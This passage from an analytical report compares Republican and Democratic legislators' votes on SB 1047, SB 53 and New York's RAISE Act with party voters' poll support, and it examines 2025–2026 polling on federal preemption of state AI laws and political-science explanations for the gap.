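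Measured against David Binder Research's more favorable poll, the difference between Republican legislators and Republican voters grows to 61 points, and Democratic legislators are 8 points less supportive than their party's voters. By either poll, Democratic legislators did little or nothing to widen the partisan gap.

The answer depends a good deal on how members who didn't vote are counted. A bill in California normally needs a majority of all seats, 41 in the Assembly or 21 in the Senate, so not voting has the same effect on the result as voting no, and members can use this to oppose a bill quietly. In September 2025, for instance, a housing bill by Wiener passed the Senate 21–8, according to the California State Senate's *Senate Daily Summary* (2025). It had exactly the votes it needed, and 11 senators did not vote.

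Two of the Democrats who didn't vote on SB 1047 were on sick leave. The other 13 nonvoters, including all six Republicans, voted on the bills just before and after it. They evidently had a chance to vote on SB 1047 and chose not to, though they may not all have been at their desks when it came up, because members can add votes after the roll call.

An earlier committee vote also suggests that some Republicans opposed the bill before they said so. *Roll Call*, a page in LegiScan's database of state legislation, shows that the Assembly's privacy committee approved the bill with eight Democrats in favor, nobody against and all three Republicans absent. The three Republicans, Diane Dixon, Josh Hoover and Joe Patterson, later voted no on the floor, even though Wiener had since softened the bill. One of the eight Democrats, Jacqui Irwin, switched to no.

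Among members who voted, 87% of Democrats and 18% of Republicans supported the bill. This 69-point gap is no smaller than the gap when nonvoters are included.

Early reports made the opposition look smaller than it was. Ghaffary (2024), reporting for Bloomberg, gave the first tally as 41–9, before members had added late votes. The American Prospect noted that the 41 included at least two Republicans, so Democrats alone did not supply the 41 votes the bill needed until later that day. A release from Senator Scott Wiener's office, *Senator Wiener’s Landmark AI Bill Passes Assembly*, gives the vote as 49–15. Each figure is one vote off the official count. The release also calls the vote bipartisan, which is accurate only in the sense that two Republicans joined 46 Democrats.

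### Did the gap grow between first and final votes?

California's Senate voted twice on both SB 1047 and SB 53, once before sending the bill to the Assembly and once to accept the Assembly's changes. Opposition to each bill grew between the two votes, but Republican support probably fell sharply only for SB 53.

In May 2024, the Senate passed SB 1047 by 32–1, with seven senators not voting. The vote probably split along party lines. Plural Policy, another legislative database, lists 31 Democrats and 9 Republicans in the Senate later in the session, after Senator Marie Alvarado-Gil had left the Democrats. In May there were therefore 32 Democrats and eight Republicans, which matches the 32 ayes and the eight senators who voted no or didn't vote. The match could be a coincidence, since each Democrat who didn't vote aye could have been offset by a Republican who did. But the simplest reading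 is that no Republican voted for the bill and seven of the eight avoided voting against it.

The final vote in August was 29–9, according to *Senator Wiener's Landmark AI Bill Heads to the Governor*, a release from Senator Scott Wiener's office. The release calls this vote bipartisan too. If so, at least one of the nine Republicans voted aye and at least one Democrat voted no. Republican support can't have dropped much if it started at or near zero. More likely, Republicans who had not voted in May voted no in August.

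SB 53, by contrast, first passed the Senate 37–0, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. Plural Policy lists 30 Democrats and 10 Republicans in the 2025 Senate, so at least 7 of the 10 Republicans (70%) voted for the bill and none voted against it.

The final vote, on 13 September 2025, was 29–8. At most three of the eight opponents had not voted the first time, so at least five switched from aye to no. The official summary doesn't give the senators' parties. Five other bills, including one on public campaign financing and one on workers' rights, had the same 29–8 result over the same two days, which suggests that a bloc of senators regularly voted together. If all eight opponents were Republicans, Republican support fell from at least seven senators to at most two.

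The two votes were on very different bills, however. The Senate's first version had whistleblower protections and the plan for a public computing cluster, but not the safety frameworks and incident reports that Wiener added in July. A senator could consistently have supported the first version and opposed the second. But the bill didn't get steadily stricter over the session, so that can't be a simple explanation for the opposition in the Senate. The privacy committee had voted 10–0 for a July version that was stricter than September's.

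In Carnegie's 2025 survey, Republican voters leaned against a state computing cluster, so Republican senators may have been more accommodating than their own voters on that part of SB 53. This makes the first vote on the bill look even less partisan.

### New York's two chambers

*Sen. Gounardes’ AI Safety Bill Passes the State Senate* (Gounardes, 2025) announced the RAISE Act's passage on 12 June 2025 but gave no vote count. The commonly cited totals are 58–1 in the Senate and 119–22 in the Assembly. If those are right, the number of seats each party held limits how many Republicans could have voted for or against the bill.

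Democrats held 41 of the Senate's 63 seats. Even if all 41 voted for the bill, at least 17 of the 22 Republicans (77%) must have done so too. Beacon Research's poll, with the doubts already described, put support among Republican voters at 82%. So there is no sign that Republican senators opposed the bill more than Republican voters did.

In the Assembly, Democrats held 103 of the 150 seats, so at least 16 of the 47 Republicans, or 34%, voted aye. If all 22 noes came from Republicans, which seems likely but isn't certain, at most 25 Republicans, or 53%, voted aye. Support among Republican members would then be roughly 30 to 50 points below Beacon's figure for Republican voters. Both chambers considered the same bill, so a general difference between politicians and voters can't explain why Assembly and Senate Republicans voted so differently.

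The table compares each vote, except the Assembly's vote on SB 53, with the closest polling. Estimates marked "probably" rest on the party-line assumptions above. The range for voters on SB 1047 covers the four California polls on the bill.

| Vote | Aye–no | Not voting | Republican legislators voting aye | Republican voters in favor | Democratic legislators voting aye | Democratic voters in favor |
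|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, Senate, first | 32–1 | 7 | Probably 0% | 44–73% | Probably 100% | 68–82% |
| SB 1047, Assembly | 48–16 | 15 | 12% | 44–73% | 74% | 68–82% |
| SB 1047, Senate, final | 29–9 | 2 | Probably few | 44–73% | Probably about 90% | 68–82% |
| SB 53, Senate, first | 37–0 | 3 | 70–100% | 84% for whistleblower protection, under 42% for the cluster | 90–100% | 86% and 56% |
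| SB 53, Senate, final | 29–8 | 3 | Probably 0–20% | No poll of the bill | Probably 90–97% | No poll of the bill |
| RAISE Act, Senate | 58–1 | 4 | At least 77% | 82% | At least 88% | 87% |
| RAISE Act, Assembly | 119–22 | 9 | Probably 34–53% | 82% | Probably 91–100% | 87% |

New York's votes can't show whether the gap grew over time, because each chamber voted on the bill only once before sending it to Hochul. Legislators later passed the amendments she had asked for, but those replaced most of the bill.

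### How a yes-or-no vote changes the gap

A legislature can look more divided than the public even if every legislator does what voters want. Suppose ten Republican legislators each follow the majority of Republican voters in their district, and those voters' support for a bill ranges from 35% to 53% across the districts, in two-point steps. Average support is 44%, as in AIPI's July poll, but only two districts have a majority in favor, so only 20% of the legislators vote aye. If Democratic support averages 71% and is above half in every district, all the Democratic legislators vote aye. The gap between the parties is then 27 points among voters and 80 points among legislators.

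This happens because a legislator who narrowly prefers to reject a bill casts the same vote as one who detests it. If support is just above half in one party and just below half in the other, a small difference in opinion can produce a large difference in votes. A vote can also hide a real difference when majorities of both parties agree. For example, a bill supported by 85% of Democrats and 65% of Republicans would naturally receive a unanimous vote.

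The effect can't fully explain the Assembly's vote on SB 1047, though, because most polls found more Republican voters supporting the bill than opposing it. That was true even in AIPI's July poll, the least favorable to the bill of the polls with party figures. If Republican members had followed the larger group of Republican voters, most would have voted aye, and the yes-or-no format would have made them look more supportive than their voters.

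Legislators could still have been following Republican opinion if Republican voters actually opposed the bill. The bill's lead among Republicans in July was within the margin of error, and a question that included the Chamber's objections might well have found more Republicans opposed. But Republican support would then have to be well below what David Binder Research found. Legislators also answer to independents and Democrats in their districts, who were generally more favorable to the bill, which makes the nine noes and six missing votes harder to explain by constituent opinion.

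About 70% of Democratic voters favored the bill. In a yes-or-no vote, nearly every Democratic Assembly member should therefore have voted aye if they were all following their party's voters, but a quarter didn't. By this standard, Democratic members were less united behind the bill than their voters' views would predict.

### Leaders who crossed party lines

On 15 August 2024, eight of California's Democrats in Congress wrote to Newsom urging him to veto SB 1047. Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House science committee, organized the letter. She and two other signers, Anna Eshoo and Ro Khanna, represented parts of Silicon Valley. A day later, Nancy Pelosi, the former House speaker, came out against the bill and called it "ill-informed", KQED reported. The American Prospect reports that this seems to have been the first time in her decades in Congress that she had opposed a state bill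 by a fellow Democrat.

These nine made up 22.5% of California's 40 House Democrats. By comparison, 11% of Assembly Democrats voted against the bill, and 7% of Democratic voters in AIPI's July poll wanted Newsom to veto it. These figures aren't exactly comparable, because the other 31 House Democrats may have had views they didn't publish, and 27% of Democratic voters were unsure. Still, opposition was clearly more common among California's House Democrats than among Democratic voters.

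Newsom then vetoed SB 1047, though few Democratic voters had wanted him to. More Republicans in the July poll also wanted him to sign the bill than to veto it, but the difference was within the margin of error. He signed SB 53 a year later, so he didn't oppose every frontier AI law.

The best-known person to cross party lines in the other direction was Elon Musk, who had endorsed Donald Trump in July and came out for SB 1047 on 26 August. Days earlier, he had discussed the bill with Dan Hendrycks, who had helped write it, directed the Center for AI Safety and advised Musk's company xAI. Musk's support is weak evidence about Republican leaders in general, because he held no office, spoke for no party and had warned about the dangers of AI for at least a decade.

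Democratic leaders disagreed with one another about SB 1047, and some of the most prominent agreed with most Assembly Republicans, so politicians were not uniformly more partisan than the public. Legislators did divide sharply by party, mainly because so few Republicans voted for the bill.

### Policy insiders compared with voters

POLITICO and the Citrin Center also compared voters with "policy influencers", a broader group than elected officials, in an April 2025 poll of 718 influencers and 1,025 registered voters in California. The Daily Caller News Foundation's *California Voters Are Straying From Their Dem Leaders, Poll Finds* reports that 58% of influencers and 50% of voters thought AI was harming traditional jobs. But about 25% of influencers expected AI to "displace" workers, compared with 34% of voters. Each difference is a little larger than its margin of error of about 6 points.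 Influencers were not consistently more or less worried than voters, and neither question was about frontier AI laws.

Jack Citrin, who helped direct the poll, said the influencers' views were much more alike than voters' and that it was the electorate that had polarized. This is nearly the reverse of what happened in the Assembly, probably because the influencers were mostly Democrats and so had less party disagreement to begin with.

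A second poll, in the summer of 2025, compared voters with 512 policy influencers, all subscribers to POLITICO Pro, a paid policy news service. *Poll shows California policy influencers want harsher social media laws than voters* reports that 75% of the influencers supported fact-checking of social media posts, compared with 60% of all voters and 71% of Democratic voters. On removing potential hate speech, 62% of influencers were in favor, compared with 53% of all voters and 66% of Democratic voters. The influencers were heavily Democratic, which could explain most of the gap between them and voters overall on these two policies.

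Neither article reports the influencers' answers by party, so the polls can't show whether Republican and Democratic influencers disagreed more than Republican and Democratic voters did. The summer article gives AI results only for voters.

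## How firm was Republican support?

Republican support for SB 1047 was soft. In July 2024, more than a third of California Republicans didn't know how their legislator should vote on the bill. The share who would have rewarded a legislator for backing it was barely larger than the share who would have punished one for doing so.

In 2025, national Republican leaders began pushing for preemption, meaning a federal law or order that overrides state laws. Most Republican voters did not support it at first, but in one poll they changed sides when the question presented the issue as Republicans against Democrats. By 2026, large majorities of Republicans nationwide wanted some kind of AI safety rules, though few preferred that the states write them.

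### How many Republicans had made up their minds?

People can agree with a policy a pollster describes without having thought about it before. In AIPI's July 2024 poll, 23% of Republicans were unsure whether they supported SB 1047, but 36% were unsure how their state legislators should vote on it. The same people answered both questions, so at least 13% of Republicans took a side on the bill but were then unsure how their legislators should vote. By then they had read about eight of the bill's provisions and seen both sides' arguments twice, so the extra information had not made them more certain.

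Republican opposition was not firm either. It fell from 33% on the first question to 25% on the second, while support fell from 44% to 39%. Democrats were no more decided. Their support fell from 71% to 56%, and the share who were unsure rose from 19% to 34%. Nearly half of independents had no view on how legislators should vote.

### Would voters have rewarded the bills' supporters?

AIPI also asked how respondents' votes would be affected if their state representative supported SB 1047. In the Future of Life Institute crosstabs, 30% of Republicans said they would be more likely to vote for that representative, 25% said they would be more likely to vote against them, and 45% said it wouldn't make a difference. The 5-point lead has a margin of error of about 15 points, because the effective sample was about 90 Republicans. Many California Republicans also have a Democratic representative,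 whom they might never vote for regardless of the bill.

Shelter gave New York's legislators a much more encouraging figure from Beacon Research's May 2025 poll, in which 64% of voters said they would be more likely to support a candidate who backed the RAISE Act and 4% said they would be less likely. Shelter does not break this result down by party or account for the other 32%.

| Poll | Candidate's position | More likely to support | Less likely | No difference |
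|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIPI, July 2024, all Californians | Backs SB 1047 | 38% | 16% | 47% |
| AIPI, July 2024, Republicans | Backs SB 1047 | 30% | 25% | 45% |
| Beacon Research, May 2025, all New York voters | Backs the RAISE Act | 64% | 4% | Not reported |
| Demand Progress, Nov. 2025, Republicans nationwide | Backs a ban on state AI laws | 35% | 40% | Not offered |
| Public Policy Polling, May 2026, one California district | Voted to weaken "AI guardrails" | 9% | 43% | 23% |

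These answers mostly reflect what people think of the policy. In AIPI's poll, the share more likely to vote for a supporter of the bill was about two thirds of the share who supported it, among both Republicans (30% vs. 44%) and Democrats (47% vs. 71%). In Beacon's poll, it was about three quarters (64% vs. 84%). Beacon's higher figure therefore comes largely from higher support for the bill, and is little evidence that New Yorkers cared more about the issue.

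Such questions also predict votes poorly because they tell respondents how a legislator voted, which most voters never learn, and leave out most other things that matter in an election, often including the candidate's party. The answer "more likely" also doesn't show how large the change is, so someone whose chance of voting for a candidate rises from 95% to 96% gives the same answer as someone who switches parties.

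Small changes in a poll question can change the results a lot. In November 2025, the advocacy group Demand Progress asked Democrats how they would react if their own Democratic member of Congress supported a Republican bill to block state AI laws. According to the group's *National AI Toplines* (2025), 61% would be less likely to support that member and 15% more likely, a difference of 46 points. When the group asked instead about a challenger in the next primary, 49% would be more likely to support one and 30% less likely, a difference of 19 points. The question about a challenger is closer to a real choice, because a member loses a primary only if voters prefer someone else.

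AI was also not a leading issue for most voters in 2024. That September, AIPI itself described AI as "less salient as a political issue than other topics". Its salience had probably risen somewhat by May 2026. In a Fox News poll that month, 40% of registered voters thought it was extremely urgent for the federal government to address AI regulation, and another 37% thought it very urgent (Balara, 2026, *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation*). But voters can call many problems urgent when a pollster asks about them one at a time.

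### What happened when the question named people on each side?

A party cue is information about which politicians or parties back a policy. Voters may use it in place of knowledge about the policy itself. No pollster seems to have told respondents that SB 1047 was a Democratic bill that most Republican legislators declined to support. The nearest thing to a test of this cue is a question in the September 2024 poll that Ball and Colson wrote for AIPI.

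The poll listed the California bill's backers as most of the state legislature, the Los Angeles Times, the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, Elon Musk and the service workers' union SEIU California. It listed the critics as Nancy Pelosi, San Francisco's mayor London Breed, various academic and civil society organizations, and many AI startups and investors. Republicans sided with the backers by 47% to 38%, Democrats by 50% to 32% and independents by 45% to 28%.

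The party gap on this question was 3 points, well within its margin of error of about 9 points. It had been 15 points on the previous set of arguments, which included no names. The gap narrowed because Democrats' agreement with the bill's supporters fell from 61% to 50%, while Republicans' agreement went from 46% to 47%. Democrats may have been reacting to Pelosi's opposition or Musk's support. But the question also included new arguments from the critics, which could have lowered Democrats' agreement even without the names.

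Even if the names mattered, their effects on Republicans could have canceled out. A Republican who liked Musk and disliked Pelosi had two reasons to side with the backers, but the union and the Democratic legislature were reasons not to. The 47% shows only the net result. To measure the effect of a clear party cue, a pollster would have to tell a random half of respondents that Democrats supported the bill and Republicans opposed it, and tell the other half nothing about parties.

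### Did support last once Republican leaders wanted to block state laws?

In May 2025, the House of Representatives narrowly passed a budget bill that included a ten-year ban on state AI laws. The Senate rejected the ban 99–1 that summer. Republican leaders tried again in November, using the annual military spending bill, but failed. In December, Trump signed an executive order that set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and authorized withholding federal funds from states that don't comply (The Regulatory Review, *President Trump Targets State AI Regulations*, 2026).

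Polls on preemption show whether Republican voters took their leaders' side in a dispute about state AI regulation, but they don't measure support for SB 53 or the RAISE Act. A Republican could dislike both laws and still think Washington should let states make their own AI laws, or could care mainly about state laws that protect children.

At first, more Republicans opposed a federal ban on state AI rules than supported it. Echelon Insights surveyed 1,022 voters for Common Sense Media, a children's advocacy group that was leading a coalition against the ban. The group's *New Poll Reveals Strong Bipartisan Opposition to Proposed Ban* (2025) reports that Republicans opposed putting the ban in the budget bill by 50% to 31%. If about 380 respondents were Republicans, the margin of error on that lead is about 9 points. Opposition was higher when the question gave a reason. Among Republicans,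 68% thought Congress should not prohibit state rules because doing so could roll back protections for children, and 78% agreed that "we shouldn't force states to sit on the sidelines for a full decade". The 50% figure is the best one to use because it comes from the plainest question.

The Institute for Family Studies, a research group critical of preemption, polled voters on it with YouGov in June and November. The June question was unusually neutral, asking whether voters favored a ten-year federal ban on state AI regulation without giving arguments for either side. The institute's *Americans Oppose the AI Regulation Moratorium by a 3-to-1 Margin* reports that Trump voters opposed the ban by more than 20 points. In November, they opposed adding a ban to the military spending bill by 43% to 25%, according to the institute's *Poll: Americans Reject AI Preemption in NDAA 3-to-1*. The second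 push by Republican leaders had therefore not won over many of their voters, though 32% of Trump voters were unsure.

Demand Progress surveyed 2,257 likely voters in the same month, and the results suggest this opposition was fragile. The table shows Republican answers to four of the survey's questions, with the Echelon and November YouGov results for comparison.

| Poll (2025) | Question | Group | Let states regulate | Block states | Unsure |
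|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Echelon Insights, May | Ten-year ban in the budget bill | Republicans | 50% | 31% | 19% |
| YouGov, Nov. | Ban in the military spending bill | Trump voters | 43% | 25% | 32% |
| Demand Progress, Nov. | A bill in Congress to block state AI laws | Republicans | 47% | 41% | 11% |
| Demand Progress, Nov. | Ban in the military spending bill, with each party's argument | Republicans | 32% | 44% | 25% |
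| Demand Progress, Nov. | Federal minimum plus state laws, or one national standard | Republicans | 38% | 46% | 16% |
| Demand Progress, Nov. | If Congress sets a standard, may states go further? | Republicans | 44% | 40% | 16% |

When Demand Progress asked about state AI regulation without naming a party, slightly more Republicans wanted to let states regulate AI than wanted to stop them. When it framed the issue as a dispute between Republicans and Democrats, Republicans took their own party's side by 12 points. Democrats went from favoring state regulation by 27 points to favoring the Democratic argument by 49. The gap between the parties in support for the states' side grew from 10 points to 33.

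This is the clearest sign that Republican opinion on state AI laws could follow party lines. But the question that named the parties also mentioned the military budget and a national security argument, and Republicans might have shifted because of the security argument even if it had not been attributed to anyone. Demand Progress also did not assign the versions at random, and about a fifth of its respondents did not answer the later question.

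The last two rows of the table are further evidence of weak opinions. Demand Progress asked these questions one after the other, both about whether states could add rules to a federal standard. Republicans favored a single national standard by 8 points, then favored letting states go further by 4. Democrats favored letting states add rules by 37 points and then by 42. Each Republican lead is within its margin of error, but the 12-point swing between two similar questions suggests that many Republicans had no fixed view.

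### Were Republicans in blue states different?

Republicans in California and New York may have been more open to preemption than Republicans elsewhere. *The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence* (Toscano and Stone, 2026) reports a survey of almost 6,200 Americans for the Institute for Family Studies. Each respondent read about one hypothetical candidate for Congress in their district. The researchers randomly chose the candidate's party and position on AI, then asked whether the position made the respondent more or less likely to support the candidate.

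Nationwide, Trump voters and conservative nonvoters were nearly neutral about candidates who supported preemption. They opposed Republican candidates who supported it in the states Trump had won most easily, but favored them in the states where he had done worst, which include California and New York. Perhaps Republicans in these states see preemption as protection from a Democratic legislature, but the survey had no question about their reasons.

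Random assignment makes this better evidence than an ordinary question about voting. But it shows how a position changes what people say about a candidate, not how they vote, and Toscano and Stone advise taking such answers "with a grain of salt". They also pooled the blue states, so the result for California or New York alone could differ.

Polls taken after Trump's order do not show whether blue-state Republicans supported state AI laws. In December 2025, Morning Consult told 1,800 registered voters about the order and found that 57% wanted states to be able to pass AI laws, while 24% wanted to prohibit such laws. Tech Oversight Project's *National Tracking Poll* (2026) gives these results only for the whole sample, 38% of which was Republican. If everyone who wanted to prohibit state laws were Republican, they would make up 64% of the Republicans surveyed (439 / 688), so a majority of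 Republicans could have supported prohibiting them.

In a 2026 POLITICO poll, 59% of Trump voters wanted the federal government to set the rules on AI, while 24% preferred to leave them to the states. Harris voters also preferred federal rules, by 51% to 27%, according to *Job losses, China threats split GOP on Trump's AI agenda* (POLITICO, 2026). These results don't show support for preemption, because 73% of all voters in the Echelon poll wanted both levels of government to regulate AI, and someone with that view might well choose the federal government when asked to name one. Only 13% of Trump voters wanted the federal government to stay out and leave AI to the market.

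### What voters in Jay Obernolte's district were asked

Jay Obernolte, a Republican who represents California's 23rd congressional district, has been one of the main drafters of federal AI legislation. The Tech Oversight Project, which campaigns for stricter regulation of technology companies, hired Public Policy Polling to survey 866 likely primary voters in his district on 14 and 15 May 2026. In the survey, 56% wanted Congress to keep California's existing AI laws, 16% wanted it to weaken them and 29% were unsure.

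The question was heavily loaded. Public Policy Polling told respondents that Obernolte's bill would "weaken or water down" laws that protect people from "massive loss to human life, biological weapons, and chemical weapons". It gave no argument for the bill, such as the cost to companies of following different rules in each state. The next question was about a candidate who had voted to weaken "potentially life-saving AI guardrails". Given this wording, it is surprising that 45% of respondents did not choose to keep the laws.

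The pollster published no results by party, so Republican support can only be estimated from the totals. Republicans made up 41% of the sample, Democrats 35% and independents 24%. At most about 40% of Republicans wanted to weaken the laws, and that assumes everyone who gave that answer was a Republican. The share who wanted to keep the laws is less certain. If 75% to 85% of Democrats and 55% to 60% of independents wanted to keep them, between about 29% and 40% of Republicans did. Those Democratic and independent shares are guesses, but they suggest that the district's majority for keeping the laws may not have included most of its Republicans.

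The Tech Oversight Project, which sponsored the poll, announced in *TOP-PPP POLL* (2026) that voters overwhelmingly rejected Obernolte's AI agenda. The poll is weak evidence for that claim and even weaker evidence about Republicans. It also can't show how Republicans would respond to a partisan fight over preemption, because the question named Obernolte without giving his party. By early June, preemption was not purely a Republican proposal. *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years* (Kelley, 2026) reported on a House plan with support from both parties.

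### A similar bill in Massachusetts

Massachusetts is a more useful comparison because pollsters there described a bill much like SB 53 and reported how strongly each party's voters supported its parts. The MassINC Polling Group surveyed 1,264 registered voters from 23 June to 1 July 2026, according to its summary, *Massachusetts voters support state oversight of powerful AI models* (2026). Anthropic, which had supported SB 53, paid for the poll.

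*How Massachusetts Sees AI* (Koczela, 2026) reports that 75% of respondents supported, and 13% opposed, making the largest AI companies assess catastrophic risks, publish safety plans and report serious incidents to the state's Attorney General, with penalties for those that didn't. It gives no party split for that question, but does for nine separate rules. On average, 75% of Democrats, 71% of independents and others, and 56% of Republicans strongly supported each rule. GBH, Boston's public broadcaster, mistakenly reported the 56% as average support among all respondents. Average strong support among all respondents was 68%.

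In the Massachusetts poll, more than half of Republicans strongly supported a typical rule, which suggests firmer opinion than anything AIPI found in 2024. The share is also in line with the 56% of California Republicans who strongly supported whistleblower protection in Carnegie's 2025 survey. But the Massachusetts question mentioned biological weapons and mass casualties and gave no objections. The poll also asked about each rule separately, and Republicans liked most of SB 1047's provisions better than the bill itself. If a fifth of the sample was Republican, the margin of error on a single Republican figure would be about 8 points.

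### Republican views of AI rules in 2026

National polls in 2026 consistently found that most Republicans supported AI safety rules, including some that Trump had not adopted. Morning Consult surveyed 750 Republican voters from 8 to 10 May for Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group. In ARI's *National Tracking Poll* (2026), 77% supported testing advanced AI systems for national security risks before release, which the question described as a plan Trump was considering. Later in the poll, 71% wanted the law to require independent testing of the most advanced systems, 17% preferred voluntary testing by companies and 12% wanted no testing standards.

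The 71% is more informative because that question did not mention Trump. But it came after three questions that quoted Trump or other administration officials, mostly in favor of safeguards. Republican respondents had just heard that their party's leaders wanted some oversight, so the poll can't show whether they would have kept their views if those leaders had opposed it.

On 2 June, Trump signed an order that asked developers to voluntarily submit their models for government review. About a week later, AIPI polled likely voters on a formal government review before the most advanced models could be widely released. Support was 64% among Republicans, 76% among Democrats and 63% among independents, the Star-Telegram reported. The 12-point gap between Republicans and Democrats is similar to the gap in most polls of SB 1047, though this poll was about a federal policy.

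There is also some evidence that Republican support for AI rules can withstand counterarguments. The Program for Public Consultation (2025) at the University of Maryland gives respondents background information and arguments for and against each policy before asking for their view. In its survey, 77% of Republicans and 76% of Democrats wanted companies to disclose, on request, how they had trained AI systems that make decisions. Most respondents found the argument about government overreach convincing, but many of them still supported the policy. Overall support was stable, at 74% compared with 72% in 2024.

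Republican support for AI safety seems weaker when a poll question mentions competition with China. In POLITICO's poll, Trump voters who identified with his MAGA movement split 42% to 42% between making AI safe and developing it as fast as possible to beat China. Among other Trump voters, 54% put safety first even if China developed AI faster. *Trump and AI*, a September poll of 1,007 likely voters, asked only whether people prioritized safety or innovation and mentioned no drawbacks. Among Republicans, 73% chose safety and 18% innovation, close to the Democrats' 80% and 10%.

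*Trump and AI* (2026) also suggests that many Republicans didn't know where Trump stood. Forty-two percent thought he put innovation first, 28% thought he put safety first, and 30% were unsure. Although 77% of Republicans approved of his performance as president, only 40% approved of his handling of AI, while 18% disapproved and 42% were unsure.

Their uncertainty is understandable, because Republican politicians disagreed about AI. Days after that poll, ABC News' *Trump breaks with many Republican midterm candidates, voters on key tech issues* (2026) reported that Trump had called warnings about AI a "hoax" and argued against comprehensive federal regulation. That same month, Mike Rogers, the Republican Senate candidate in Michigan, called for slower AI development so that the government could catch up. Republican voters could therefore support safety rules in 2026 without breaking with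 their party, and the polls don't show how many would still have supported them if party leaders had all been opposed.

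## Why might officials divide more sharply than their voters?

In AIPI's polls, about 52% of Republican voters supported SB 1047, but only 12% of Republicans in the California State Assembly voted for it. Political scientists have several explanations for gaps like this, and more than one could be right. A good explanation also has to account for cases where most Republican legislators didn't vote against a bill. Most Republicans in New York's Senate seem to have voted for the RAISE Act, and no Republican in California's Senate voted against the first version of SB 53. Ideally, it would also explain why some Democrats opposed SB 1047.

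Roll calls record votes and not reasons, so any account of why nine Assembly Republicans voted no is largely inference.

### A described policy and a general view of regulation

Voters may have judged the specific policy, while legislators applied a general position on regulation. Christopher Ellis and James Stimson distinguish operational ideology, a person's views on particular policies, from symbolic ideology, the label (such as "conservative") that a person identifies with. The two often conflict. *Bias In Perceptions of Public Opinion Among Political Elites* (Broockman and Skovron, 2017) cites Ellis and Stimson for the finding that Americans tend to have liberal views on specific policies. A Republican voter who answers a poll question about testing AI for dangerous capabilities only needs a view on testing. A Republican legislator votes on many bills that regulate business, and applying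 a general position to them is quicker than judging each one afresh.

If this is right, Republican legislators should answer like Republican voters when a policy is described to them, but differ from Democratic legislators when asked about the role of government. Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff (2026), in *How New Issues Become Polarized*, found roughly this in a survey of 129 state legislative offices in late 2021 and early 2022. 45% would have supported making companies perform risk assessments for certain AI products, with no significant difference between the parties. The parties also agreed that it was better to start regulating AI right away than to wait. But 67% of Democrats preferred formal regulation to softer oversight, compared with 38% of Republicans, and Republicans were 31 points less supportive of increasing the government's capacity and expertise in AI.

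California's Republican voters showed a similar pattern in 2024, accepting most duties on developers but giving much less support to a new state regulator. Republican legislators' opinions on AI may therefore be closer to their voters' opinions than their votes on the bills suggest.

The survey is weak evidence, though. Only about 2% of the offices that Jacobson and colleagues contacted took part, and none were in California. The sample had around 43 Democrats and 84 Republicans, so the margin of error on the 29-point gap over formal regulation is about 17 points. The survey also predates ChatGPT.

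Jacobson and colleagues also studied how four state AI laws passed. In 2019, Illinois legislators of both parties supported a law requiring employers to notify applicants and get their consent before using AI to review video interviews. Two years later, some Republicans opposed an amendment that made certain employers report the race of their applicants and hires, even though the amendment had no enforcement provisions. The researchers suggest that agreement on light rules can be a "pseudo-consensus", in which Republicans accept a weak rule to avoid a stronger one and Democrats accept it as a first step. This could explain why California's Senate passed SB 53 unanimously at first, when the bill protected whistleblowers but did not yet require safety frameworks.

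Some California Republicans in Congress have stated a general position on AI. In NOTUS's 2026 article *I Tried to Document How Every Member of Congress Feels About AI*, Tom McClintock writes that "the less government is involved in this, the better". Vince Fong says that more regulation now would stifle innovation. Neither was discussing a state bill, but a state legislator with the same view would have found it easy to oppose SB 1047.

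Republican voters seem less likely than Republican officials to apply a general view of regulation to AI. Cobb County Courier's *Poll finds bipartisan agreement on a key issue* reports that pollsters expected the parties to differ on whether the government should strictly regulate AI, because they differ on regulating business. Instead, 58% of Americans agreed that it should, with hardly any difference by party. Steven Kull, who directs the University of Maryland's Program for Public Consultation, said in a statement quoted by GovTech that the public is wary of government regulation but "more wary of the unconstrained development and use of AI".

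New York is the main problem for this explanation. The RAISE Act, as first passed, banned companies from deploying unreasonably risky models, which is clearly formal regulation. New York's Republican senators presumably have general views similar to those of Republican legislators in California.

### Inattentive voters and organized interests

A legislator who votes against a popular bill risks little if few voters have heard of it. More than a third of the Republicans in AIPI's July poll didn't know how their legislator should vote on SB 1047, even after reading about it, so not many would have noticed a no vote. Because lobbyists do notice, legislators probably follow organized interests more closely than voters on issues like this, and Republicans are probably especially responsive when those interests are businesses.

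Jacobson and colleagues asked legislators to rank seven groups by how important it was to listen to them on AI policy. Republicans ranked private companies a standard deviation higher than Democrats did, the largest difference between the parties. Two bills in Colorado show how this might affect votes. In 2021, ten insurance associations and two chambers of commerce opposed a bill on AI in insurance pricing or asked for major changes, and the bill passed on a party-line vote. A year later, only two witnesses, both from the industry, opposed a bill restricting facial recognition. Six academics supported it, and Republicans split. But the second bill restricted police and schools rather than private insurers, so Republicans might have viewed it more favorably even with the same witnesses.

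SB 1047 looked more like the insurance bill. In August 2024, the California Chamber of Commerce (CalChamber, 2024) reported that it was leading a coalition of business and industry groups against the bill. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz hired a lobbyist close to Newsom, according to The American Prospect, and the startup accelerator Y Combinator formally lobbied in California for the first time. Anthropic came closest to being an ally in the industry, but it did not quite endorse the amended bill in its letter.

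Business opposition can't fully explain why officials divided more sharply. Nearly three quarters of Assembly Democrats voted for SB 1047 despite the lobbying. Business groups including the Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress, a technology trade group, also opposed SB 53 in July 2025. By then, the Assembly's judiciary committee had passed the bill 12–0, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. Republicans may have minded SB 53 less because it required less of companies, or the industry may have lobbied less hard against it.

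Some Republicans also distrust technology companies, which sets these companies apart from most businesses. Devon Mathis, an Assembly Republican who voted for SB 1047, gave this as a reason, saying that large technology companies should have to follow at least a few rules, according to ABC News' *California advances landmark legislation to regulate large AI models*. He also mentioned the danger of power and water failures. In Los Angeles Times' *AI safety bill passes California Legislature* (2024), he says that guardrails are needed to make companies "responsible players". His reasons are close to what many Republican voters told pollsters, but only one other Assembly Republican voted for the bill.

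### Misjudging the voters

Legislators may want to follow their voters but misjudge what those voters think. In October 2014, Broockman and Skovron surveyed about 1,800 candidates for state legislatures, 685 of whom already held office. They asked each candidate what percentage of people in their district would agree with statements on issues such as gun control and abortion. They compared these guesses with district opinion, which they estimated from a national survey of 56,200 people. The table shows some of the results, plus two economic issues from a smaller set of questions in 2012.

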